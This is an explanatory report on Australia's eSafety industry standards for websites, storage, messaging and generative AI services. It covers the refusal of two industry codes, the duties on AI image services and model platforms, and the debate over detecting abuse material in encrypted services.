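# Australia's eSafety industry standards for generative AI, nudify services and encrypted services

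## Why eSafety rejected two industry codes and wrote its own rules

Australia's eSafety industry standards are two sets of binding rules about the worst illegal material online, chiefly child sexual abuse material and material that promotes terrorism. One covers most websites and apps, file and photo storage, some generative AI services and the platforms that distribute AI models. The other covers email, messaging, online dating and multiplayer games. Both took effect on 22 December 2024 and apply to any company, Australian or foreign, whose service people in Australia can use.

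The office of the eSafety Commissioner, or eSafety, wrote the standards. It was established in 2015, and Julie Inman Grant was Commissioner throughout the events of 2023 to 2026. Its main powers come from the Online Safety Act 2021, which took effect in January 2022. Under the Act, the technology industry first drafts its own rules, and eSafety decides whether they are good enough. In 2023 the industry submitted eight sets of rules, and eSafety rejected two of them.

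### Codes, standards and the test a code must pass

Most of eSafety's powers work after the fact. It can order a service to take down specific illegal material within 24 hours, but only once someone has posted it. It can also make companies report on how they meet a list of government expectations, but those expectations are not binding. eSafety's *Explanatory Statement* (2024), which accompanied the messaging standard, argues that codes and standards fill this gap because they can oblige a company to act before anyone complains.

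The Act divides the online industry into eight sections: social media, messaging and similar services, websites and apps, search engines, app stores, hosting companies, internet providers, and makers and sellers of equipment. eSafety can ask industry associations to draft a code for each section. It may register a code only if the code meets several conditions, most importantly that it provides "appropriate community safeguards" on matters of substantial relevance to the community. That wording leaves much to the Commissioner's judgement. If she refuses a code, she can consult the public and then write a standard in its place, which is as enforceable as a code.

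In documents that eSafety (2025) released, the Commissioner notes that she has "no power to draft the content of industry codes, or to amend a code". She can send comments, and in this case she sent many pages of them, but she must ultimately accept or reject each code as a whole. A code with a few serious gaps is therefore rejected in full, just like one that is bad throughout.

The eight codes covered "class 1" material, which Australia's classification scheme for films, games and publications has refused to classify or would refuse. It is illegal to sell, hire, advertise or import such material in Australia. The codes split it into two groups. Class 1A is child sexual exploitation material, pro-terror material, and extreme crime and violence. Class 1B is other crime and violence material and drug-related material. The scheme takes account of literary, artistic, educational and scientific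 merit, so violence alone does not make a scene class 1B. Pornography and other material that adults may lawfully see is mostly "class 2", which the industry covered later in separate codes.

Much of the dispute between eSafety and the industry was about a narrower category, known material. This is child sexual abuse or pro-terror material that has already been verified by a recognised organisation with legal permission to view it. The organisation gives each file a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. Online services can then use hash matching, which compares the hashes of files their users upload with those in a database. A match means the file is a copy of something a person has already judged to be illegal. Newly made abuse images have no hash in any database, so a file that doesn't match may still be illegal.

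By 2023, more than 200 organisations used PhotoDNA, one of the common matching tools, and eSafety put the error rate of such tools at about 1 in 50 billion. That figure covers false matches, but the results also depend on whether people correctly judged what to include in the database. Those judgements matter more for terrorism than for child abuse. The Interactive Games and Entertainment Association (IGEA), which represents the video games industry, asked eSafety for further direction on how to determine what counts as pro-terror material in its *Response to Draft Relevant Electronic Services Standard* (2024), and cited the conflict in the Middle East as a case that called for nuance.

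### The drafting, 2022 to 2023

eSafety published a position paper in September 2021 setting out what it hoped the codes would contain. The formal request came on 11 April 2022. According to eSafety's *Background to the Phase 1 industry codes*, the notices went to six bodies: the games association, Digital Industry Group Inc, Communications Alliance, the software industry's BSA, and the trade associations for mobile telecommunications and for suppliers of consumer electronics. The first deadline was 9 September 2022. eSafety moved it to 18 November, and the associations submitted all eight drafts on that day.

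On 9 February 2023 Inman Grant told the industry associations that none of the eight draft codes was likely to pass. Some of her objections were about legal wording. The drafts for websites and for messaging applied to "Australian end-users", meaning people who ordinarily live in Australia, while the relevant part of the Act concerns end-users in Australia, wherever they normally live. Other objections were about substance. In eSafety's *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code* (2023), the letter about websites and storage, she said the draft fell short of a set of voluntary principles against child sexual exploitation that Apple, Google, Microsoft, Dropbox and others had endorsed since 2020. Those principles included combating the spread of *new* abuse material. The associations were therefore offering less in an enforceable code than some of the largest companies had already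 promised voluntarily.

The associations submitted revised codes on 31 March 2023. Inman Grant made her decision on 31 May and announced it the next day. The five codes she approved, for social media, internet providers, equipment, app stores and hosting companies, came into force on 16 December 2023.

The eSafety Commissioner held back the search engine code because she thought it did not deal with material that generative AI in search might produce, such as deepfake child abuse images or extremist propaganda. Companies had announced plans to add generative AI to search after drafting of the code began. The associations submitted a new version in August, eSafety registered it in September, and it took effect in March 2024.

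eSafety gave the industry another chance to revise the search code but not the other two. This was most likely because the search problem was new, while both sides had already stated their positions on storage and messaging and were no longer changing them. eSafety later wrote in the Explanatory Statement that it did not expect further discussion to produce codes that met the test.

### What was wrong with the storage and website code

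The Act's term for this section of the industry is "designated internet services", a near catch-all that includes most websites and apps, along with file and photo storage such as iCloud, Google Drive and OneDrive. The refused code sorted these services into three tiers by risk. Pornography and gore sites were automatically placed in Tier 1, the highest. Shops, news sites and health information pages were in Tier 3 and had no duties unless they added a significant new feature that raised their risk. Storage services were outside the tiers, in a category with its own list of duties.

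eSafety agreed with the tiered approach. Its complaint was about what the associations had left off the list for storage.

The most important omission was that storage services, unlike Tier 1 services, did not have to look for known child sexual abuse material. eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) cites research that offenders abused image hosts and online storage sites more often than other kinds of site to distribute such images. It adds that people can distribute material from a private storage account just by sharing the log-in details. eSafety had asked for a detection duty in February, but the associations answered that they could not agree to one "due to privacy concerns and key differences in service offerings".

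eSafety accepted that people expect privacy for their stored files. Its reply was that hash-matching tools "do not review the actual content", that there were options to suit small companies as well as large ones, and that some major storage services already used such tools. It had also argued in February that abused children have a privacy interest of their own, which offenders violate again each time they share the images.

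This is a good answer to the fear that a company will look through its customers' photographs, because a tool that only compares fingerprints reveals nothing about a file that doesn't match. It is a weaker answer to someone who objects to a company checking private files at all. The software still has to process every file, and some of the storage services that eSafety had in mind combined automated detection with human review. The argument also depends on the company being able to read the file in order to fingerprint it. Under end-to-end encryption it can't, and that problem became a separate dispute once eSafety began drafting.

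The second gap concerned new material. Tier 1 services had to invest in disrupting and deterring child abuse and pro-terror material, including images that no organisation had yet verified, but storage services again had no such duty. eSafety conceded that in many cases nobody had yet effectively tested and deployed tools for spotting new abuse material at scale. It was therefore asking storage companies only to invest in tackling the problem, including emerging risks such as deepfakes.

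eSafety was also concerned about how the code dealt with companies enforcing their own terms of use. The code required storage services to have systems for dealing with breaches of their policies, but a service that considered itself unable to review reported material did not have to enforce those policies. eSafety accepted that some providers cannot tell what is in a customer's account. But it worried that companies would judge their capability by how they had already built the product, and would then have no reason to change the design. It also pointed out that a provider that cannot inspect a file can still make enquiries or warn the user.

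### What was wrong with the messaging code

"Relevant electronic services" are those that let people communicate with each other: email, text and instant messaging, chat, dating services and online games. In the Explanatory Statement, eSafety gives four reasons for refusing this code, which overlap heavily with its reasons for refusing the other code.

eSafety's first objection to this code was also about detection. The code did not require encrypted services or "closed communication" services to detect and remove known material, even when they were capable of doing so. eSafety's *Fact sheet* (2023) defines a closed communication service as one on which people can reach each other only if they already have contact details such as a phone number or email address. Email is one example. According to eSafety, Inman Grant named email and "some partially encrypted messaging services" as the services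 the code exempted when she announced the decision.

The November 2022 draft required only very large Tier 1 services to look for known child abuse material. In eSafety's *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code* (2023) on the messaging code, the Commissioner wanted the duty to cover every Tier 1 service, as well as closed and encrypted services. She proposed that closed and encrypted services use "systems, processes and/or technologies", so a provider could choose something other than an automated scanner, and she acknowledged that encryption and phone carriers' networks limit the tools available. By May, eSafety's reasons no longer included the complaint about smaller Tier 1 services, presumably because the associations had given way, but they still included the complaint about email and encrypted services.

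eSafety's next objection was to the duty to act and invest against abuse and pro-terror material. The code took too little account of how much the services differ in what they can do, and the result was "a very low bar" for many of them. Closed services such as email providers also had no duty to employ trust and safety staff, the people who handle abuse on a platform. And the enforcement gap in the storage code turned up again: providers who considered themselves unable to review material did not have to apply their own policies. In February eSafety had stressed that it was not demanding any particular penalty, such as closing an account, in every case. It wanted companies to use the procedures they said they had.

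eSafety's *Statement on end-to-end encryption and draft industry standards* explains that the social media code, which eSafety accepted, requires higher-risk social media services to use technology to detect and remove known images. If eSafety had accepted all eight codes as written, a large social network could have been required to check for an image that email and cloud storage services were not. That distinction is defensible because people treat an inbox differently from a public page, which is roughly the industry's privacy objection.

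In support of eSafety's position, Inman Grant cited a 285 per cent rise in reports of child sexual exploitation material in the first quarter of 2023, compared with a year earlier. This doesn't prove much, since reports can rise because more people know where to send them, and the figure does not separate storage and messaging from the rest of the internet. The answers eSafety had extracted from seven providers in 2022, including Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Snap, are more persuasive. Some used hash matching on every service eSafety asked about, while others used it on only some. Response times to user reports ranged from four minutes to two days, or up to 19 days where a case needed a second review. These differences make it hard to conclude that detection was impractical, or that all companies would adopt it unprompted.

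### From refusal to binding standards

eSafety did not start from a blank page. It took the industry's drafts as its base, repaired the parts it had objected to and added new measures on generative AI. It also changed things that had not featured in the refusal. The games association complained that eSafety had never explicitly given gaming as a reason for rejecting the messaging code, and yet the draft standard redefined gaming services by their "primary functionality". On IGEA's reading, a game that lets players share a picture as an avatar might now fall into neither of the two gaming categories. It is a small example of what the industry lost along with the codes. It had chosen the definitions before, and now it could only comment on them.

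The final rules are the DIS Standard, for designated internet services, and the RES Standard, for relevant electronic services. Each puts certain kinds of service into fixed categories with set duties. Most other services assess their own risk and place themselves in Tier 1, 2 or 3, with the heaviest duties in Tier 1. eSafety kept self-assessment even though it had warned in February 2023 that companies might underestimate their own risk.

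eSafety got most of what it had wanted on detection. According to its *Fact sheet* (2024) on the RES Standard, Tier 1 services and those in the "pre-assessed" categories, which include closed communication services, must detect and remove known child sexual abuse material. Where that is not technically feasible or reasonably practicable, they must take appropriate alternative action, and there are exceptions for encryption.

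The duty to invest in better tools applies only to larger services. Messaging services that are Tier 1 or pre-assessed, and Tier 1 websites and apps, are covered if they have more than a million monthly users in Australia. Storage services are covered if they have more than 500,000. eSafety defends these thresholds as a way to spare small companies, and admits that services below them are exempt. This is somewhat at odds with its February letter on storage, in which it worried about offenders finding shelter on smaller and less mainstream platforms.

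eSafety released both drafts on 20 November 2023 and took comments until 21 December, with extensions for those who asked. It received 51 written submissions and held two roundtables. eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety* gives 21 June 2024 as the date of registration. Parliament could still disallow the standards at that stage. eSafety issued supplementary explanatory statements on 14 November, after parliamentary scrutiny, and the period for disallowance ended four days later with both standards intact. They commenced on 22 December 2024, a year and six days after the social media code.

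## What the standards require of generative AI services and model platforms

The rules on generative AI are in the eSafety Commissioner's DIS Standard (2024), which covers "designated internet services" such as websites, apps and storage. eSafety included them because people were already using generative AI to make deepfake child sexual exploitation material, according to its fact sheet on the standard. Services that the public can use to generate pornography or illegal material have the heaviest duties. Sites for sharing AI models have lighter duties, and companies that sell models to other businesses have hardly any.

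### Which AI services face the heaviest duties

Section 6 of the standard defines a "high impact generative AI DIS" as a service that uses machine learning models to let people produce material and is "capable of being used to generate synthetic high impact material". The definition excludes any service whose controls make the risk of such use "immaterial".

Services easily meet the machine learning part of the definition, which covers chatbots, image generators and photo editors with an AI feature, whether they make a new picture or alter an existing one. So whether a service falls in the category depends on what counts as "high impact" and "immaterial".

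"High impact" refers to Australia's classification scheme. For an AI service, the threshold for films and games is X18+, the rating for explicit sex between consenting adults, and for publications it is Category 2 Restricted. Material the scheme would refuse to classify, such as child sexual exploitation material, also counts. The standard uses a lower threshold, R18+, for pornography and gore sites where users post material, because eSafety considers a site devoted to R18+ content more likely to carry refused material. In eSafety's view, an AI service that can make some R18+ images is not necessarily more likely to make child abuse images, but one that can make pornography is. The ability to make legal pornography therefore brings a service into the category, even though none of the category's duties concern legal pornography.

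Read literally, the definition is circular. A service is in the category if it can generate high impact material, but the meaning of "high impact material" depends on whether the service is in the category. eSafety's explanations make clear that X18+ is the correct threshold, but are less clear about how to apply a rating designed for filmed sex to a computer-generated image. eSafety noted that the Classification Board had no specific guidelines for synthetic content, and left providers to make their own assessments.

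The standard does not define "immaterial", but the eSafety Commissioner's *Phase 1 Standards (Class 1A and 1B Material) Regulatory Guidance* (2024) says a risk is immaterial if its consequences are likely to be insignificant or if it is very unlikely to occur. eSafety thinks the consequences of generating something like child abuse material are almost always significant, so in practice only the likelihood matters. Providers must assess the service as users receive it, with its filters running, rather than the underlying model alone. The guidance identifies custom pornography generators, "nudify" type models and virtual girlfriend apps as higher risks.

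### What those services must do

Section 22(3) lists the minimum duties of a high impact generative AI service. The most demanding is to "prevent" its AI features from generating child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, with no "reasonable steps" qualifier. The provider must also regularly review and test its models for this risk, then promptly adjust them and add safeguards. The stated aim of those adjustments is only to reduce misuse, which suggests that eSafety did not expect prevention to be perfect.

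The provider's systems must automatically detect child sexual abuse material in training data, in users' prompts and in outputs, and must act on what they find. The standard suggests hash matching, keyword lists and classifiers, which are programs that estimate what an image or text contains. Hash matching can find known images in training data, but for newly generated outputs a provider has to rely on classifiers, which eSafety accepts may be less accurate.

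Another duty is to make the model's outputs identifiable as AI-generated, for instance by embedding a marker of their origin, which could help police avoid searching for a child who doesn't exist.

The remaining duties in section 22(3) are about what users see. The service must show a prominent warning to anyone in Australia who specifically looks for images of child sexual abuse, covering the risks and criminality of accessing them. If a user's request contains terms with known links to child exploitation, whatever the service generates must come with information on how to report such material or find support. eSafety wants providers to consult police on this information, because it could otherwise prompt many reports of AI images that aren't marked as AI-made.

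Sections 20 and 21 add the duty to detect and remove *known* child sexual abuse and pro-terror material. eSafety says even a service that only makes new images can comply, by checking the images people upload as part of a prompt. The exceptions for feasibility and encryption apply here too.

Services in this category also have more routine duties on terms of use, staffing and complaints. Unusually, the complaints tool must let people report material the service is *capable* of generating, so a user who discovers a weakness can report it before anyone exploits it.

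Section 23 requires any service in this category with an average of 1,000,000 or more monthly users in Australia to invest in better tools, a duty that also applies to large Tier 1 websites and storage services. An AI service's yearly development program must also aim to reduce the risks from AI-generated class 1 material more broadly, and include work with other organisations. Communications Alliance (2024), the telecommunications body that helped draft the refused codes, objected that a million users is only about 4 per cent of the population. It wanted 10 per cent, or about 2.5 million users, which it said would match the EU and UK, but eSafety kept the threshold at one million.

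The threshold may matter less than either side assumed. The AI services with a million Australian users are probably mostly large general-purpose ones, whose companies are also best placed to argue that their controls make the risk immaterial. If they succeed, they leave the category and no longer have the development duty. A small nudify site stays in the category but has too few users for the duty to apply.

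Section 33 is much broader, because it applies to every designated internet service, including the lowest-risk ones. A provider that decides to add or remove a feature must tell eSafety as soon as practicable, and again once it has made the change. It does not have to give notice if it reasonably believes the change will not significantly increase the risk of people using the service to generate high impact material. For services outside the high impact AI category, the lower R18+ threshold applies. An ordinary photo app that adds a tool capable of producing realistic nudes may therefore have to notify eSafety even if the tool could never produce anything rated X18+. Under the eSafety Commissioner's guidance, two weeks is good practice for giving notice.

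### Lighter duties for model platforms and business suppliers

A model distribution platform is a service that lets users upload machine learning models and whose purposes include making them available. Hugging Face is an example, and the definition also covers general code-sharing sites that host some models. The platform is responsible for the models and everything stored alongside them, such as forums, guides and sample images, but mostly not for what someone makes with a model after downloading it.

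A model platform meets its obligations mainly through its contract with users. Under section 13(3), its terms must require the account holder to have taken "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that an uploaded model will generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The terms must also allow the platform to restrict or delete a model, or end the agreement, if someone uses the model to generate such material. If the platform learns that an uploader did not take appropriate steps, it must enforce its rights appropriately, and in court it would have to produce evidence that it did.

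Under section 15(4), a platform that becomes aware that someone has used one of its models to generate abuse or pro-terror material must take appropriate action, such as limiting access to the model. eSafety intends this to apply even when the person downloaded the model and ran it elsewhere, although the platform isn't responsible for the images a downloaded model produces.

Section 22(2) also requires platforms to deter and disrupt misuse, using technology where appropriate. If eSafety asks, they must report how much abuse and pro-terror material they identified, where identifying it is technically feasible. Section 36(7) also requires them to report how many models broke the terms on such material, how they found those models and what they did about them. eSafety could not ask for such a report until the standard had been in force for a year, and it can ask only once in any 12 months.

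Sections 20 and 21 do not apply to model platforms, so the platforms have no specific duty to scan for known material. They also have no duty to test the models people upload. A platform could still decide that scanning its sample images is an appropriate way to disrupt misuse. eSafety could press it to do so, but the case would be harder to make than for a storage service.

The most questionable part of the design is its treatment of platforms that let visitors run a model on the site. A note to the definition excludes these platforms from the high impact generative AI service category, even if the hosted model can generate pornography or refused material. A website with one image model and a prompt box may therefore be subject to all of section 22(3), while one with the same prompt box and thousands of user-uploaded models is not. A nudify operator might try to exploit this by letting users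 upload models. eSafety could reply that a service fitting several categories generally belongs to the one closest to its predominant purpose, though the note weakens that argument.

Companies that supply pre-trained models to other businesses are "enterprise" services, which the standard places in Tier 3, its lowest risk tier. They must keep records, answer certain requests from eSafety and give notice of riskier features. The standard does not require them to test the model for child abuse material or to filter its training data.

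### Four services compared

The table applies these categories to four typical services.

| Service | Category | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot whose safeguards make pornography and refused material very unlikely | Outside the high impact category; the provider assesses its own risk and chooses a tier | Depends on the tier; at least records and notice of riskier features |
| A nudify site with no effective block on photos of children | High impact generative AI service | Everything in section 22(3), plus checks on uploaded images, staffing and reporting |
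| A site where users upload and download models | Model distribution platform | Terms that bind uploaders, action on known misuse, deterrence and reporting |
| A pre-trained model sold to businesses | Enterprise service, Tier 3 | Records, answers to eSafety and notice of riskier features |

The chatbot's classification is the least stable because it depends on how well the safeguards work, and users keep finding ways round them. The eSafety Commissioner's guidance acknowledges that even general-purpose services that clearly prohibit such material "typically involve some risk" of this. If someone publishes a reliable way round the filters, the chatbot may fall into the high impact category until the provider fixes it.

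The nudify site is in the category because someone can upload a photo of a child, and a sexualised nude of a child would be refused classification. If the operator effectively blocked children's photos and the site made only nudes of adults, it could fall outside the category, because the guidance gives "high impact nudity" as an example of R18+ material, which is below the threshold. If the site also made explicit sexual images of adults, it would stay in the category, but section 22(3) would still not stop it from making nudes of adults without their consent.

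The standard therefore does not ban nudify services or fake nudes of adults as such. According to eSafety's fact sheet, the category may include "some apps" that nudify images without effective controls against their use on children. A woman whose colleague runs her photo through one of these sites would have to rely on other laws.

The rules may restrict nudify sites more in practice than this suggests. An operator has to distinguish a 17-year-old from an adult using only a photograph, and doing so reliably would probably mean refusing many pictures of young adults. Some operators may prefer to block Australian users.

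### Objections to the AI rules

Some providers wanted eSafety to remove the generative AI categories and wait for the government's wider AI reforms. In its opening remarks on AI, Communications Alliance instead supported "proportionate and targeted" obligations, but pointed out that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources was already leading work on AI regulation across the government. The Digital Industry Group (DIGI, 2024) complained more generally that the draft standards differed from the registered codes, often for unclear reasons. Child rights groups wanted the AI categories to cover the right services. eSafety kept the categories and said it had worked with the department to focus on high-risk consumer services.

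Taken alone, the phrase "capable of" would cover almost any general image generator, since people can misuse most of them with enough effort. Communications Alliance similarly complained that the draft's risk assessments examined a service "in a vacuum" and ignored its existing safeguards. In the final text, eSafety clarified that a service with adequate controls is not in the high impact category, and it required risk assessments to consider such controls. This is a reasonable answer to the concern about breadth, but whether a service falls in the category now depends mostly on how "immaterial" is interpreted.

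Neither the standard nor the guidance defines "very low likelihood" numerically or specifies whether to measure it per prompt or across the whole service. The choice matters because a filter that fails once in a million attempts still fails ten times a day if people make ten million attempts a day. The guidance refers to the likelihood of high impact material "occurring on the service", which, read strictly, would mean that no very large service could qualify for the exception. eSafety presumably doesn't intend that, since the exception would then be useless to the companies with the best safeguards.

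The provider makes the first judgement, and eSafety can demand the risk assessment behind it. A careful company may gain less than it seems from leaving the category. To reduce risk, the guidance recommends checks on training data, prompts and outputs, which are largely what section 22(3) requires anyway. By leaving, the company mainly avoids the reporting, complaints and investment duties.

Communications Alliance raised the most serious industry objection, that the company offering an AI service often has little or no control over the technology inside it. A small business that builds an app on another company's model can't retrain the model or inspect the data behind it. eSafety replied in the first note to section 22(3) that a provider without the visibility or control to use every safeguard must rely on those available to it. For example, it could filter prompts and outputs even if it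 can't change the training data.

That is sensible, but the note does not address whether the provider could have chosen a model that gave it more control. eSafety had raised a similar worry about companies' design choices when it refused the storage code. Communications Alliance wanted a feasibility test throughout the standards, but in the final text the explicit exception for what is not feasible applies only to detecting known material. A provider that cannot fully "prevent" abuse images can therefore point to the note about relying on other tools, but it has no clear defence in the main text.

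According to eSafety, several large providers and industry associations called the draft duties on model platforms and model developers disproportionate and not feasible. In response, eSafety removed some duties from platforms, which the draft had called "machine learning model platform services". It also dropped the specific duties on enterprise services and put all of those services in Tier 3. It limited the duties on model developers "at this stage", while the market develops and the government considers broader regulation.

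A company that only sells its model to businesses has no duty to make it safer, for instance by removing abuse images from its training data, even though it is best able to do so. The business that deploys the model has the duty but may only be able to filter its inputs and outputs. Buyers can demand safer models from their suppliers, and a developer that also runs its own public chatbot has to assess that service separately. Still, the standard relies on commercial pressure to influence model developers, even though a direct duty would probably achieve most if it applied to them. eSafety has said it could vary the standard or write another one as AI services change.

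Models that run on a person's own computer are even harder to regulate. The Act's definition of a designated internet service covers services that give access to material, or deliver it, over an internet connection. A program that generates images offline seems to fall outside that definition, and it may no longer have a provider. The standard addresses this mainly by requiring the platform that supplied the model to respond once it learns of misuse. Limiting access prevents new downloads from that platform, but people who already have the model can keep using and sharing it.

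## The dispute over encrypted messages and storage

eSafety's duty to detect known abuse material assumes that a company can check the files its customers send or store. End-to-end encryption takes that ability away. The sender's device scrambles each message or photo before sending it, and only the recipient's device has the key to unscramble it. Encrypted storage works in much the same way, except that the key stays with the person who uploaded the files. The company carries or stores data it can't read.

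Ordinary hash matching on the company's servers then fails, because the fingerprint of an encrypted file does not match that of the original. A verified abuse image would go through undetected.

A company could get round this by keeping its own key, often called a back door, but the service would then no longer be end-to-end encrypted. Alternatively, its app could use client-side scanning, which checks each file on the user's device before encrypting it and blocks or reports any match. The encryption works as before, but someone other than the sender and recipient may learn something about what was sent. Much of the dispute is about whether that counts as weakening encryption.

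### The November 2023 drafts and their critics

The drafts required higher-risk services to detect and remove known material where this was technically feasible. According to eSafety's explanatory statement, deciding what was feasible meant considering factors such as the expected cost and whether that cost was reasonable given the risk. Neither draft had an exception for encryption, but eSafety said in a separate discussion paper that it did not expect companies to design weaknesses into end-to-end encrypted services.

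Apple (2024) objected in its submission of 22 January that the drafts did not contain this assurance. The industry codes that eSafety had already registered protected encryption in their binding text. Those codes do not require companies to build a systematic weakness into an encrypted service, build a new decryption capability, make encryption less effective or monitor private communications between users. Apple wanted eSafety to write equally clear protection into the standards. The request was hard to refuse because eSafety claimed that the same protections already applied.

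Apple also opposed any scanning of private files, although it had designed a system to detect known abuse images in iCloud Photos, running partly on users' devices and partly on its servers. After consulting child safety advocates, human rights organisations and security specialists, it concluded that it could not deploy the system without endangering users' privacy and security. Apple is not a neutral judge, because it promotes its products partly on privacy, but it had spent years on the research.

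A tool that searches for abuse images can be adapted to search for material about someone's politics, religion or health. Apple's main worry was that once a company built such a tool, governments with weaker legal protections would demand these other searches: "if we are forced to build it, they will come". It added that Australian police sometimes need a warrant to search private communications, whereas the draft standards could make companies search everyone's without any suspicion. Apple thought only Parliament should make a change that large.

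Forty organisations and more than 560 individuals jointly urged eSafety not to force encrypted services to adopt client-side scanning. They warned that it would produce false positives, create new vulnerabilities for attackers to exploit and make it easy to extend the search to other content.

eSafety reported that privacy and digital rights groups generally supported binding rules against child abuse material, but that their key concern was the lack of an exception for encryption. Large companies and industry associations raised similar concerns.

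### The case for detection

According to eSafety's summary of the submissions, child protection groups asked for stronger wording on technical feasibility in the drafts, because they thought the exception could leave platforms with little responsibility to prioritise children's safety. They also wanted companies to carry out their development programs in good faith, so that token spending would not satisfy the duty to invest in better tools.

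Encrypted services are an example of the first problem. If a company can avoid the duty because of how it designed its product, offenders have a reason to choose that product.

eSafety returned to its argument that abused children have a privacy interest too. It added that adult survivors have described their anxiety about images of their abuse being online, and the silencing effect it has on them. eSafety also cited a United Nations comment on children's rights in the digital environment. Where states consider encryption an appropriate way to protect children's privacy, they should also consider measures that make it possible to detect and report abuse. That supports the aim, but it doesn't explain how a company could detect anything in a file it can't read.

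The evidence for hash matching itself is good. In its guidance, the eSafety Commissioner cites an external audit of 538,922 images and videos in the database run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit. The audit found that 99.99 per cent of the files, all but about 50, met the US federal definition of child pornography. This shows that people had sorted the list accurately, at least under American law. The audit did not cover lists of pro-terror material, which is harder to judge.

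The detection duty covers only *known* child abuse material, which has to include images. This limit weakens some of Apple's objections. Apple pointed to parents who had got into trouble over innocent pictures of their babies, but a new family photo is not in a database of verified abuse images. Apple also feared that companies would have to find and remove memoirs and news reports, because the definition of child sexual abuse material includes material that "describes" abuse. The detection duty does not cover text without images.

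Apple's main worry, however, is that a government could use a hash-matching tool to search for things other than abuse images, and accuracy wouldn't prevent that. The tool looks for whatever is on its list, so a government that could change the list could add a political leaflet, for example.

It is also unclear how much scanning would reduce abuse. eSafety expected the standards to bring a greater net benefit than the alternatives, but it could not calculate a benefit-cost ratio because it had no data on how much harm each option would prevent. It therefore justifies detection more by the seriousness of the harm than by a measured effect.

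### What the final standards require

eSafety wrote the encryption safeguard into the final standards. Under section 20(3) of the DIS Standard, a provider does not have to use a system or technology to detect known child abuse material if this is not technically feasible or reasonably practicable. It is also exempt if using the system would require it to build "a systemic weakness, or a systemic vulnerability" into the service. An end-to-end encrypted service has further protection: it need not build a new decryption capability or make its methods of encryption less effective. Section 21(5) repeats these exceptions for known pro-terror material.

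For messaging, the counterparts are sections 19(3) and 20(3) of the eSafety Commissioner's RES Standard (2024), and their wording is almost identical.

Apple therefore got three of the four protections in the registered codes, but not the one against monitoring private communications. eSafety confirmed in November 2024, after parliamentary scrutiny, that the standards do not distinguish between private communications and other parts of a service. An email provider that can read its customers' attachments may have to check them for known material, even though the emails are private.

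The meaning of the exceptions depends heavily on eSafety's explanations. In its guidance, the eSafety Commissioner treats anything possible with current technology as technically feasible, whatever it costs. Cost and proportionality matter only to whether something is "reasonably practicable". A systemic weakness must affect the security of the system as a whole and be "actual, not merely theoretical", as eSafety put it in the explanatory statement. eSafety also warned companies not to borrow the term's meaning from Australia's telecommunications law.

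A provider that relies on an exception must take "appropriate alternative action". The exceptions cover only systems and technologies, but the duty also covers processes, so a provider that can't scan anything still needs procedures such as acting on users' reports.

Under section 32 of the DIS Standard, eSafety can require a provider to report what it could not do, which available tools it rejected because of the security and encryption exceptions, and what it did instead. The provider must justify its conclusions, and eSafety can specify the report's form. Section 33 of the RES Standard is the equivalent for messaging. A company can therefore keep its encryption, but it may have to show that it seriously considered the alternatives.

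Under the first version of this arrangement, eSafety could have argued that the "alternative action" should itself weaken encryption. The eSafety Commissioner's *Supplementary Explanatory Statement RES Standard* (2024) and the matching *Supplementary Explanatory Statement DIS Standard* (2024) rule this out by specifying that alternative action will not require a systemic weakness, a new decryption capability or less effective encryption. They also provide that an encrypted service that already has some ability to decrypt need not use a detection tool if doing so would make its encryption less effective.

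These clarifications are useful, but eSafety made them in documents that explain the standards and left the standards unchanged. This is stronger than an assurance in a discussion paper, because a court can use an explanatory statement to help interpret a rule, but weaker than putting the words in the rule.

### An encrypted messenger and an encrypted photo store

A messaging app that encrypts everything its users send to each other is a "communication relevant electronic service", so the duty to detect known material applies however the company rates its own risk. The company can't match hashes on its servers without gaining access to the messages, and the encryption exception excuses it from doing that.

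The company then has to find other measures. The eSafety Commissioner suggests checking the parts of the service that aren't encrypted, such as profile pictures and group names. Another suggestion is a reporting tool that sends the company the recent messages in a conversation. This does not break the encryption, because the person reporting the messages can already read them. The company can also look for suspicious behaviour, such as accounts that frequently join and leave groups or contact many children. Some encrypted services already use such measures.

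They work best when an offender contacts a stranger or joins a large group. If two offenders exchange known images in a private chat and neither reports the other, the company will probably learn nothing from the content. Detection inside the chat would close this gap, so the child protection groups' concern about exceptions is serious.

An encrypted messenger has some duties that don't depend on reading messages. Under section 18 of the RES Standard, its users must register with a phone number, email address or other identifier, and the company must keep that information for at least two years. This could matter more than the scanning dispute to someone who wants to use a messenger anonymously. A large messenger must also invest in better tools, although it doesn't have to deploy any that the exceptions excuse it from using.

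An encrypted photo store is an "end-user managed hosting service" under the DIS Standard. If the company holds no key, the encryption exception works as it does for the messenger. A company that holds a key can't rely on that exception and would have to show that matching hashes was impracticable or would create a systemic weakness. Apple's general objection to searching private photos is not an exception in itself.

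A storage company could therefore avoid most of the detection duty by switching to end-to-end encryption. Such a switch would presumably count as a material change, and section 24 requires the company to assess beforehand which features would minimise the risk of illegal material, then adopt the most appropriate and effective ones. The company must also notify eSafety unless it reasonably believes the change won't significantly increase the risk. If eSafety asks for a compliance report, the company must describe the design features that limit what it can find. However, section 20(3) does not make the exception depend on whether the company had a good reason to encrypt.

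The storage rules are narrower for known pro-terror material than for child abuse material. Digital rights groups, some companies and industry associations had asked eSafety to limit detection to material that people share. Section 21(10) largely does this for pro-terror material. A storage company has to look for it only once the company has reason to suspect that a file is known material, that someone in Australia is storing it and that more than one user has accessed it. These conditions don't apply to child abuse material, so the rules cover even files that nobody shares.

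### Whether eSafety could require client-side scanning

The exceptions don't mention client-side scanning. The exception for new decryption capabilities may not help a provider, because client-side scanning checks a file before the app encrypts it and doesn't require decrypting anything.

The exception for making encryption less effective depends on what "methods of encryption" means. If it means the algorithms and keys, client-side scanning does not change them. If encryption is effective only when nobody but the sender and recipient can learn what a message contains, a scanner that reports matches makes it less effective. The joint submission took roughly this broader view. The wording fits the narrower view slightly better, but eSafety's promise not to undermine end-to-end encryption supports the broader one.

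A provider might do better to argue that a scanner is a systemic weakness. The software would run on every user's device, and anyone who gained control of the scanner's list could search all those devices for other material. The provider would have to persuade eSafety or a court that the weakness was actual, not just theoretical. It could also argue that scanning was not reasonably practicable. In the November 2024 statements, the eSafety Commissioner accepted that this test may take human rights into account, which helps that argument.

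Together, these arguments would probably defeat a demand for client-side scanning under the detection duty, but other duties could also apply.

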